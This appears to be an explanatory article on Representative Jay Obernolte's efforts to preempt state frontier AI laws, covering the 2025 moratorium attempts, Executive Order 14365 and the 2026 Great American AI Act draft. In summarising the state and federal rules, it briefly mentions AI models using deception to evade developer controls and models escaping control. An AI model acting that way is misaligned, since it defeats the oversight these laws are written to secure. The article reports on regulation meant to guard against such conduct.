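# Jay Obernolte's push for federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

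## Obernolte's case for one federal rule on frontier AI

Jay Obernolte is a Republican who has represented California's 23rd district in the US House of Representatives since 2021. Since 2025 he has tried to pass a federal law that would stop states from setting their own rules for how companies build frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California and New York have laws on the companies that build them, and Illinois lawmakers passed a similar measure in 2026, but Congress has not passed one. Obernolte wants Congress to write rules that would replace the states' rules.

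Obernolte knows the technology better than most legislators. In *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS, Allen introduces him as the only current member of Congress with an advanced degree in AI. Obernolte earned the degree at UCLA in 1997, and he founded a video game company, FarSight Studios, at age 20. He sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, and chairs the Science Committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology. More recently he became chairman of the House Republican Policy Committee, a post he discussed on the California politics podcast *So, Does It Matter?*

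### The task force report

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson chose Obernolte to lead a House task force on AI, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force had twelve members from each party and held 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), Obernolte dropped the usual practice of running meetings by seniority and party, and members as far apart politically as Darrell Issa and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez praised how he ran the group.

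The task force published its 273-page report, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on December 17, 2024. The members took no side on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They called the subject "complex" and listed benefits and drawbacks, which Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025) quotes. They wrote that a federal rule can bring uniformity and make compliance easier, while state rules can fit local populations and serve as experiments from which Congress can learn. They also noted that Congress could preempt some state laws and spare others. They recommended a study, as Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) report in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who later testified for a halt to state AI laws, complained on a Lawfare podcast that the report did too little about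 the growing number of differing state rules.

Obernolte still cites the report as the basis for his legislation, but it does not recommend preemption, the policy he has since put at the center of his work. In the Bloomberg Government interview of January 2, 2025, his urgent concerns were sexual deepfakes and access to AI resources for academics and entrepreneurs, not preemption. By February he was warning of a state "patchwork" and comparing AI with data privacy, where states had passed laws while Congress failed to.

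### Ceilings and floors

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but Congress decides how much state law a federal rule overrides. Suppose Congress required every developer of a frontier model to undergo an audit once a year, and one state required an audit every quarter. If Congress wrote its rule as a ceiling, the state could not require more than the federal rule, so a developer there would need only one audit a year. If Congress wrote it as a floor, the stricter state rule would survive, and the developer would need four. A floor would override only weaker state rules, such as one requiring an audit every two years.

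Congress can also preempt state law without replacing it. The quarterly rule would then no longer apply, and the developer would not have to undergo any audit. Congress did something similar in 1978 with the Airline Deregulation Act, which, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal regulation of the same matters.

### What the states require

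The state measures that matter most here are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, the first of the three, in January 2025, a year after he proposed a more sweeping bill, SB 1047. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* traces SB 1047's history. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2027. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, but Governor JB Pritzker had not yet signed it on June 5, 2026, when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that he would probably do so soon.

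The three share most of their content, as a comparison by a privacy think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, makes clear. All of them cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and all put extra duties on "large frontier developers", a class that also depends on revenue. A large developer has to write and publish a safety framework. In it the company explains:

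- at what point it would treat a model's risks as catastrophic, and what it would then do;
- how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from theft;
- how it decides on releasing a model or using it internally.

Developers also have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large firms must include their risk assessments. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including deaths or injuries and cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

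The differences lie mostly in deadlines, penalties and checks on compliance:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
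| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer could satisfy all three states on these points by following the strictest rule for each. It would report every incident within 72 hours (sooner if lives were at risk), hire an auditor and file its ownership papers. That costs money, but the rules do not contradict one another. For frontier developers, Obernolte's worry about conflicting state laws applies more to what other states might add.

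### The argument for a federal rule

Obernolte's fullest statement of his case is *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It appeared on June 4, 2026, the day they released their draft of the Great American AI Act. The op-ed opens by arguing that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so the risks cross state borders and "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Obernolte had made the same point in constitutional terms in February 2026, when he said that Congress should define which parts of AI count as interstate commerce and reserve those for itself.

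This is a good argument for a federal law, but not for barring states from setting stricter rules. A federal minimum would protect people in states without a frontier AI law just as well, and it would let Californians keep any stricter rules they had chosen. To justify a single national standard, Obernolte would also need to argue that differing state rules are harmful in themselves.

Obernolte made his most forceful case that differing state AI laws would hurt startups more than large companies at an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on May 21, 2025. He said state legislatures had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months. Big technology companies could cope with a thousand different laws, he argued, but "two innovators in a garage trying to start the next OpenAI" could not, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital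 firm General Catalyst agreed, testifying that the large companies have buildings full of lawyers.

There was little evidence at the hearing, though. When a congressman asked what a patchwork of state laws would cost, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who supported a moratorium, said it was too early for good American estimates. He cited a European figure of about 330,000 euros to comply with one element of the EU's AI Act. The number of bills introduced is also a poor measure of how many laws are in force.

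The garage example fits frontier laws especially badly. Two people in a garage do not train a model with 10^26 operations, and even if they did, the heaviest state duties would not apply until their revenue grew. Small firms have more to fear from rules on everyday uses of AI. Small and mid-sized businesses protested Colorado's 2024 law on AI developers and deployers (those who use a model in a product or service), and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, supported a federal moratorium a year later. But the rules that Obernolte's 2026 draft would leave to the states are largely rules on the use of AI.

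Obernolte made national security a more explicit part of his case in 2026. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, delivered to his own subcommittee on January 14, he said that Congress had to enact a federal framework and that the framework had to keep the United States ahead of China. He warned of cyberattacks that use AI and praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, for its report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He mostly left unexplained why security requires preemption. His reasoning is presumably that the federal government has the expertise to judge whether a model threatens the country, and that fifty state regulators would duplicate or hinder its work. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said more bluntly that with fifty different state laws, America would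 regulate itself into falling behind China. Her statement appeared in a release from the Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Security is a strong reason for federal testing of models, but it is harder to see how a state law requiring a company to publish its safety plan would interfere with that testing.

Obernolte's position on what states may still regulate has changed. In May 2025 he assured critics that under the moratorium states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, such as laws against fraud and deceptive business practices. In February 2026, at a conference of the telecommunications trade group Incompas, he spoke instead of "lanes" for state regulation of AI itself. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) reported that he praised President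 Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws because it exempted matters such as child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI. By June he and Trahan were proposing to displace only state laws that specifically regulate model development and to keep those that govern what happens after release.

His view of federal regulation also shifted, at least in public. At the February conference he argued that risk depends on use, because the same model might be unacceptably dangerous in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. He therefore wanted regulation sector by sector, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would keep judging medical devices, and CAISI would supply regulators like it with testing tools. That reasoning gives little ground for placing duties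 on model developers. The June op-ed nevertheless supports such duties, with published plans for catastrophic risks and outside audits for large frontier developers, similar to what the states had required.

### The objection that states act because Congress has not

Few of Obernolte's critics in Congress deny that a national law would be better. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat who spoke right after him at the May 2025 hearing, said that the committee's job was to write laws for the whole nation but that it kept failing to do so. Bills on privacy, social media and autonomous vehicles had all stalled, he said, and a ban on state laws was "untenable" in the meantime. Kathy Castor, another Florida Democrat, cited a letter from 40 state attorneys general that made a similar argument, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*. Lieu, the task force's other leader, said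 that December that he was open to preemption but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

Obernolte agrees that Congress has been failing to act. "Congress needs to get its act together," he said at a committee session in May 2025, quoted in IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*. But he favors pausing state AI laws rather than letting states fill the gap, because he argues that state laws contribute to federal inaction. In data privacy, he said, "the States got out ahead of us", came to feel ownership of their frameworks, and then became the chief opponents of a federal standard that would override them. He argued that a pause would keep this from happening again with AI. He said nobody wanted the pause to last the full ten years,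 and that its length was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

Others in the room gave different reasons for the failure of privacy legislation. Soto blamed Republican leaders for blocking a bill in 2024. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, a Republican, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one, and Castor blamed the technology companies. If party leaders or lobbyists stopped those bills, preempting state laws would not have saved them. It might have removed some of the pressure on Congress, since companies that face differing state laws have a reason to ask for a federal one.

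By February 2026 Obernolte still said the federal government had to "go first", but he now hoped to avoid another moratorium and put preemption and federal rules "in the same piece of legislation". The change was also practical, because anything substantive needs 60 votes in the Senate, and so needs Democrats. It could win him support from Democrats like Trahan. At the May 2025 hearing she had entered a civil rights coalition's letter against the moratorium into the record. Thirteen months later she was his co-author, and together they credited the states with "serious work".

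That credit complicates his claim that Washington should go first. In late 2025 the California Attorney General's Office opposed a new preemption proposal, arguing that state laws have often served as models for federal ones and citing the state's new rules for frontier developers. The June 2026 draft supports that argument, since its safety provisions closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois. If the moratorium had become law in the summer of 2025, those states could not have enforced such rules and would have had much less reason to write them.

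## The 2025 attempts to halt state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. They put it in H.R. 1, the budget bill for much of President Trump's agenda, which became known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text. He said the language came from Obernolte and members of the AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Ocasio-Cortez, who had praised how Obernolte ran the task force, objected that Congress had not enacted any of the task force's proposals. She blamed industry lobbying and said a moratorium would guarantee more inaction.

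The idea dates from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a "learning period" that would hold back burdensome new federal rules as well as state ones (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Thierer modeled it on a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. The AI moratorium proposed in 2025 was much broader than that law, which covered one well-defined subject.

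### What the moratorium covered

The proposed moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The full text appears in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The definition of an automated decision system covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Even a conventional credit score might have fit that definition. States could still have passed new AI laws, but they would have had little reason to do so if they could not enforce them.

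The House text exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, so on some subjects it would have blocked only part of a state's rules. A state could have prosecuted a person for distributing a sexual deepfake, for example. But according to Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, California could not have enforced its requirement that social media platforms remove such images. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* also lists bans on rent-setting algorithms, consumers' right to opt out of automated profiling, and rules on how state agencies buy AI among the affected state measures. The House text might also have blocked Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation.

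Obernolte responded to 40 state attorneys general by saying that states could still enforce general laws. He called their argument on this point "spurious", according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* likewise described the ban as covering only laws that specifically target AI.

The exemption's wording gave them less support than they suggested. It mentioned "generally applicable" laws, but only within a longer test whose conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all of them. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be removing obstacles to AI or speeding its adoption, it could not single out AI for special requirements, and any fees had to be reasonable. An ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first condition. A state would have had to argue instead that such a law does not regulate AI and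 so never came under the ban. Courts might have agreed, but the exemption did not settle the matter.

Even under Obernolte's interpretation, states would have lost the power to write rules for problems that general laws don't cover. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a House hearing on May 21 that traditional consumer protection laws cannot address every harm specific to AI.

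### Passage by the House

Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium during a 26-hour session, but his amendment failed 24–29. The committee then approved its part of the budget bill 30–24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Republicans added the criminal exemption before the floor vote, after consulting consumer protection groups. A committee spokesperson said they wanted to preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The House passed H.R. 1 on May 22 by 215–214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The close vote is weak evidence of how much support the moratorium had, because members were voting on the whole bill and paid far more attention to taxes and spending.

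Republicans could pass the budget bill without the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, because a procedure called reconciliation requires only a simple majority and they held 53 seats. But the Byrd Rule lets any senator object to a provision that does not affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

Obernolte therefore had to connect state AI laws to federal money. The same section of H.R. 1 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. He argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" this spending, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The reasoning was that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and make it harder for the government to buy. The connection was weak,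 because a city's ban on rent-setting software, for example, has no obvious effect on the Commerce Department's computers.

### The states' objections

Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on May 16. Obernolte said he was not surprised that states opposed losing some of their authority. On May 20, 35 California legislators, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders and copied Obernolte (California Legislature, 2025). The legislators agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation. They objected to ending state protections before any federal ones existed, and described chatbots that posed as medical professionals or drew children into sexual conversations.

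They also argued that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports gambling. The legislators reasoned that Congress may override state rules by regulating private companies, but may not order states to leave a subject alone. The moratorium placed no duties on any company. Their argument was serious but not certain to win. In *Murphy*, the Court also treated the Airline Deregulation Act as valid preemption because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. Supporters could have described the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right.

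On June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states joined the opposition. The group consisted of 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Like Soto, they pointed to Congress' failure to act on privacy and social media. They wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws Regulations* (2025).

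Thierer replied that a moratorium would leave plenty of law in place, including civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits. His reply addresses the charge that AI companies would have operated without any law, but not the legislators' complaint that they could not respond to new problems for a decade.

### The Senate vote

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, linked the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion program that pays for states to extend internet service. Cruz's first version mentioned BEAD, but Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, interprets it in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025) as binding every state, whether or not the state took new money.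 That version also dropped the exemption for criminal laws.

After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding. The parliamentarian then allowed it, Raw Story reported in *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. The revision created a new dispute over how much funding a state would risk by continuing to regulate AI. The bill added $500 million for broadband, but Alvarez argues that the condition probably extended to the full $42.5 billion.

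Cruz then negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn had opposed the House text in May, saying Congress could not block state protections until it passed its own. She soon turned against the compromise for the same reason, warning that it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from H.R. 1, which became law three days later.

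Alvarez attributes the defeat to procedure and poor drafting rather than near-unanimous opposition to preemption. She is right that the vote count exaggerates the opposition, because only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so most of its supporters must have voted to remove it. But the Byrd Rule contributed to the defeat only indirectly. Cruz had already satisfied the parliamentarian on the final version, but the rule limited what he could offer to win votes. Federal protections for children or artists might have won over Blackburn, but the rule excludes policy provisions of that kind. It also led him toward the broadband condition, which gave states another reason to object.

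Republicans as well as Democrats objected to the substance of the moratorium. Its Republican opponents included governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Without the majority party's support, a better-drafted ban would still have struggled. Carnegie saw two ways to revive the idea, either through another budget bill or through a bipartisan federal framework that drew on the task force report, but considered the second "particularly unlikely".

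### The defense bill

The next moratorium proposal in the House came from Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, rather than from Obernolte. Baumgartner introduced H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on September 16, 2025. He shortened the ban to five years but otherwise copied most of the House wording from H.R. 1. He also added explicit protection for general criminal laws and for states' own purchases of AI. The bill would have required the president to produce an AI action plan within 30 days and to recommend whether to extend the moratorium. It gave federal agencies no new power to impose requirements on AI systems, so it did not address the objection that had helped defeat the first attempt.

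In November, House Republican leaders looked for a faster way to pass preemption. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that they hoped to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The next day Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and urged Congress to use the defense bill or pass a separate one. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that leaders had not released any text, even though negotiators hoped to finish the defense bill that week. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill".

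States objected again in November. On November 21, California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", and asked Congress to limit the defense bill to defense matters. Four days later, 36 attorneys general, representing 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, sent a joint letter. Excluding those from the territories, 22 were Democrats and 11 were Republicans. They cited scams and harmful conversations with children, and argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new risks, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They offered to work with Congress on federal rules.

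State legislators also sent a new letter. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states signed it, which adds up to 280, not the 290 in the headline. The letter had 47 more Democratic signers and 27 fewer Republican signers than the one in June. Some Republicans may have hesitated to oppose a proposal that Trump had just endorsed.

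By December 2, the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill had failed. Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it and said leaders were looking elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican leaders could not pass it alone. They had not offered Democrats federal AI protections in return.

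### Executive Order 14365

Nine days later, on December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it is not an act of Congress and does not by itself override state law, so this one relied on lawsuits, funding and agencies' existing powers.

The executive order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and declare states that had them ineligible for some BEAD money. This revived, without a vote in Congress, the pressure that Cruz had tried to apply through H.R. 1. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national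 disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its powers against deception override state law.

Of these agencies, only the Justice Department had acted on time, setting up its task force on January 9, 2026. As of June 22, Commerce had published neither its list of laws nor the funding notice, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The communications commission could not start until Commerce finished, and the trade commission had missed its deadline.

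The Justice Department's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's AI law, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, supports a federal standard but doubts that litigation can deliver one. Each suit covers one law, which the challenger has to prove invalid. In Colorado the department also had a company already willing to sue. The White House had gone back to Congress in March to ask it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

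### Obernolte's search for a Democratic partner

Obernolte had said since the committee session in May 2025 that Congress should follow the moratorium with a comprehensive framework to support federal regulators. After the 2025 defeats, other supporters still wanted a moratorium first and a framework later. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for temporary preemption to give Congress time to write national rules. The signers stressed that existing laws would continue to apply. But after two failures, Democrats had little reason to give up state laws in return for a promise of national rules. By February, Obernolte wanted to combine preemption and the federal framework in one bill.

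Obernolte also wanted support from both parties, but his closest Democratic allies were reluctant. Lieu and Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat, had balked at the preemption requirements, according to a June 2026 news story, *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Lieu did join Obernolte in introducing a different bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, on April 27, 2026. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals on topics such as AI standards, research and federal use of the technology. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, described the bill as an effort to carry out many of the task force's recommendations, which did not include preemption.

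Trahan was a less obvious partner, since she had attacked the moratorium at a May 2025 hearing as "blanket immunity" for technology companies. But she agreed at the same hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. She objected that a moratorium would remove Congress' incentive to write a law. Her *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan* (2025) also criticized Republican leaders for blocking whistleblower protections for technology workers and a bill to let independent auditors check whether large companies obey the law. The draft that she and Obernolte released a year later included both whistleblower protections and outside audits.

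## The Great American AI Act draft and the opposition to it

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing it. Each made a concession. Obernolte accepted binding duties on companies that build frontier models, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain, and Trahan accepted a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

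Trahan explained her terms to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only alongside "the strongest possible federal standard", because preemption without one is just a moratorium. She insisted that states keep full authority over how people deploy and use AI, including in decisions about hiring, housing and health care. She also wanted preemption to expire, so that Congress would have to review it. She did not want to repeat Section 230, a 1996 law that Congress has never had to renew and that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts.

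Trahan also thought Congress was running out of time. She wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, moved her to support the bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In her May op-ed for CommonWealth Beacon, *Congress must act now on AI*, she recalled the 2020 closure of a Brooks Brothers factory in Haverhill, Massachusetts. She argued that Congress should have acted years before those workers lost their jobs, and that it still had time to act on AI.

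Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters also joined the release. Peters called the draft "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte. The draft therefore had three supporters from each party, but neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders.

### What developers would have to do

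The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) uses the same computing threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. If that revenue was above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. Hendrix expects that class to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

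Large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and would then have to follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and handles catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
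- cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

As under the state laws, all frontier developers, including smaller ones, would have to publish a transparency report, or model card, for each new model. They would also have to tell CAISI within 15 days about stolen model weights, failed safeguards or a loss of control. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Both deadlines match California's, but the 15-day deadline is looser than those in New York and Illinois, which the draft would replace.

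Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who opted in to receiving the confidential reports. A federal suit would put a state suit over the same violations on hold. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office presents this arrangement as a safeguard in case the federal government fails to enforce the law.

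Bullock, who studies catastrophic AI risks at the Institute for Law & AI, considers this the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI safety. He particularly values the power it gives the Commerce Department to write detailed rules, including minimum standards for what companies publish. California's law, SB 53, has no such provision. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms.

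### Licensed auditors and CAISI

Every six months, an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI would have to audit each large developer. The auditor would check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and whether its safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure, and the draft has each auditor propose methods for CAISI to approve.

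Bullock argues that this could work better than the audits in Illinois' SB 315. Under that law the developer pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write rules for auditors, so he expects them to compete for business by being undemanding. That incentive would remain under the federal draft, because the developer would still choose the auditor. But CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or had verified models that turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. A lot would depend on CAISI's willingness to do so, because the draft also protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they audit, unless the victim can prove willful misconduct.

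CAISI would need to grow quickly. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, up from a current budget of $15 million, and lets CAISI charge fees and pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. That is a little under a sevenfold increase in funding, though Trahan has called it tenfold. As she acknowledged to Hendrix, she and Obernolte would still have to get Congress to appropriate the money. Outside the audit system, CAISI would mostly test models and write voluntary standards.

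Bullock identifies two gaps. First, a developer might be able to ignore its auditor. The text supports him. A company would face penalties for failing to hire an auditor, give it access or file a report after the audit, but the report need only describe the actions the company took in response, "if any". CAISI could try to require corrections through its own rules, though Bullock doubts that courts would accept a broad reading of its powers. Second, the draft protects employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock writes that state laws already protect people who report violations, so the new protection would add little. Trahan's office told him it might fix both problems.

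The dates create another gap, because California would lose the power to enforce its framework requirement as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year before the federal one applied. The federal framework and audit duties would expire on the same day as preemption, three years after enactment, so they would apply for only about two of the three years in which states could not regulate development.

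### The preemption clause

Under the draft, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of "any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version.

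Because the clause says "any" and sets no size threshold, it would reach beyond the "frontier model development" that Trahan told Hendrix the federal government would take over. A company training a small model to screen job applicants would have no duties under the draft's frontier rules, yet states could not regulate how it trained the model. For these developers, the clause would work much like the 2025 moratorium, though for a shorter time and with broader exemptions.

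The draft exempts state laws of general applicability, such as ordinary consumer protection law, and preserves people's right to sue under common law. It also exempts laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its distribution and use. These exemptions are clearer than those in the 2025 House bill.

But regulating a product can force its maker to build it differently. Bullock thinks courts would consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. If Congress had wanted a test based only on wording, he argues, it could have copied the federal law on spam email, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court reviewed a California ban on selling meat from pigs treated in ways the state considered inhumane. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate.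 California argued that it was regulating only sales, but the Court ruled against it because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same logic, Bullock writes, a state rule for chatbots would probably be preempted if companies could realistically comply only by training their models differently.

The comparison is useful, but a state would have a better argument under the draft than California had in the meat case. As Bullock acknowledges, the federal meat law has broader preemption language than the draft. The draft also explicitly protects state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products, which is close to what California was trying to regulate. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would interpret it.

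### Which state laws would fall

SB 53 is the easiest case, because the draft counts the risk and release decisions in its safety framework as development. Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* was therefore wrong to report that the draft would not override the three laws. A state might still argue that its incident-reporting rules survive for incidents that happen after release.

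California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. Trahan's office and Bullock expect the draft to preempt it, though California could argue that the law regulates disclosure, not development. Nothing in the draft replaces it, because the federal model reports need not describe training data. Trahan's office objects that AB 2013 burdens startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That would be a reason to exempt small developers, but not OpenAI or Google.

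The hardest case is Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, one of many state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots. It applies to the companies that operate chatbots, so by its wording it regulates use. Bullock thinks the draft might still preempt it, because operators may be able to meet some of its requirements only through training or fine-tuning. The draft would probably leave in force other kinds of requirements, such as warnings or age limits, that an operator can meet without changing the model. A court might have to go through the Idaho law requirement by requirement.

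| State measure | Trahan's office | Bullock | The draft's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Federalized" | Would fall | Core duties fall; some incident reporting might survive |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Would fall | Almost certain to fall | Probably falls |
| California's SB 942 on watermarking AI content | Would fall in part | Does not discuss it | Unclear, since watermarks can be part of the model or added later |
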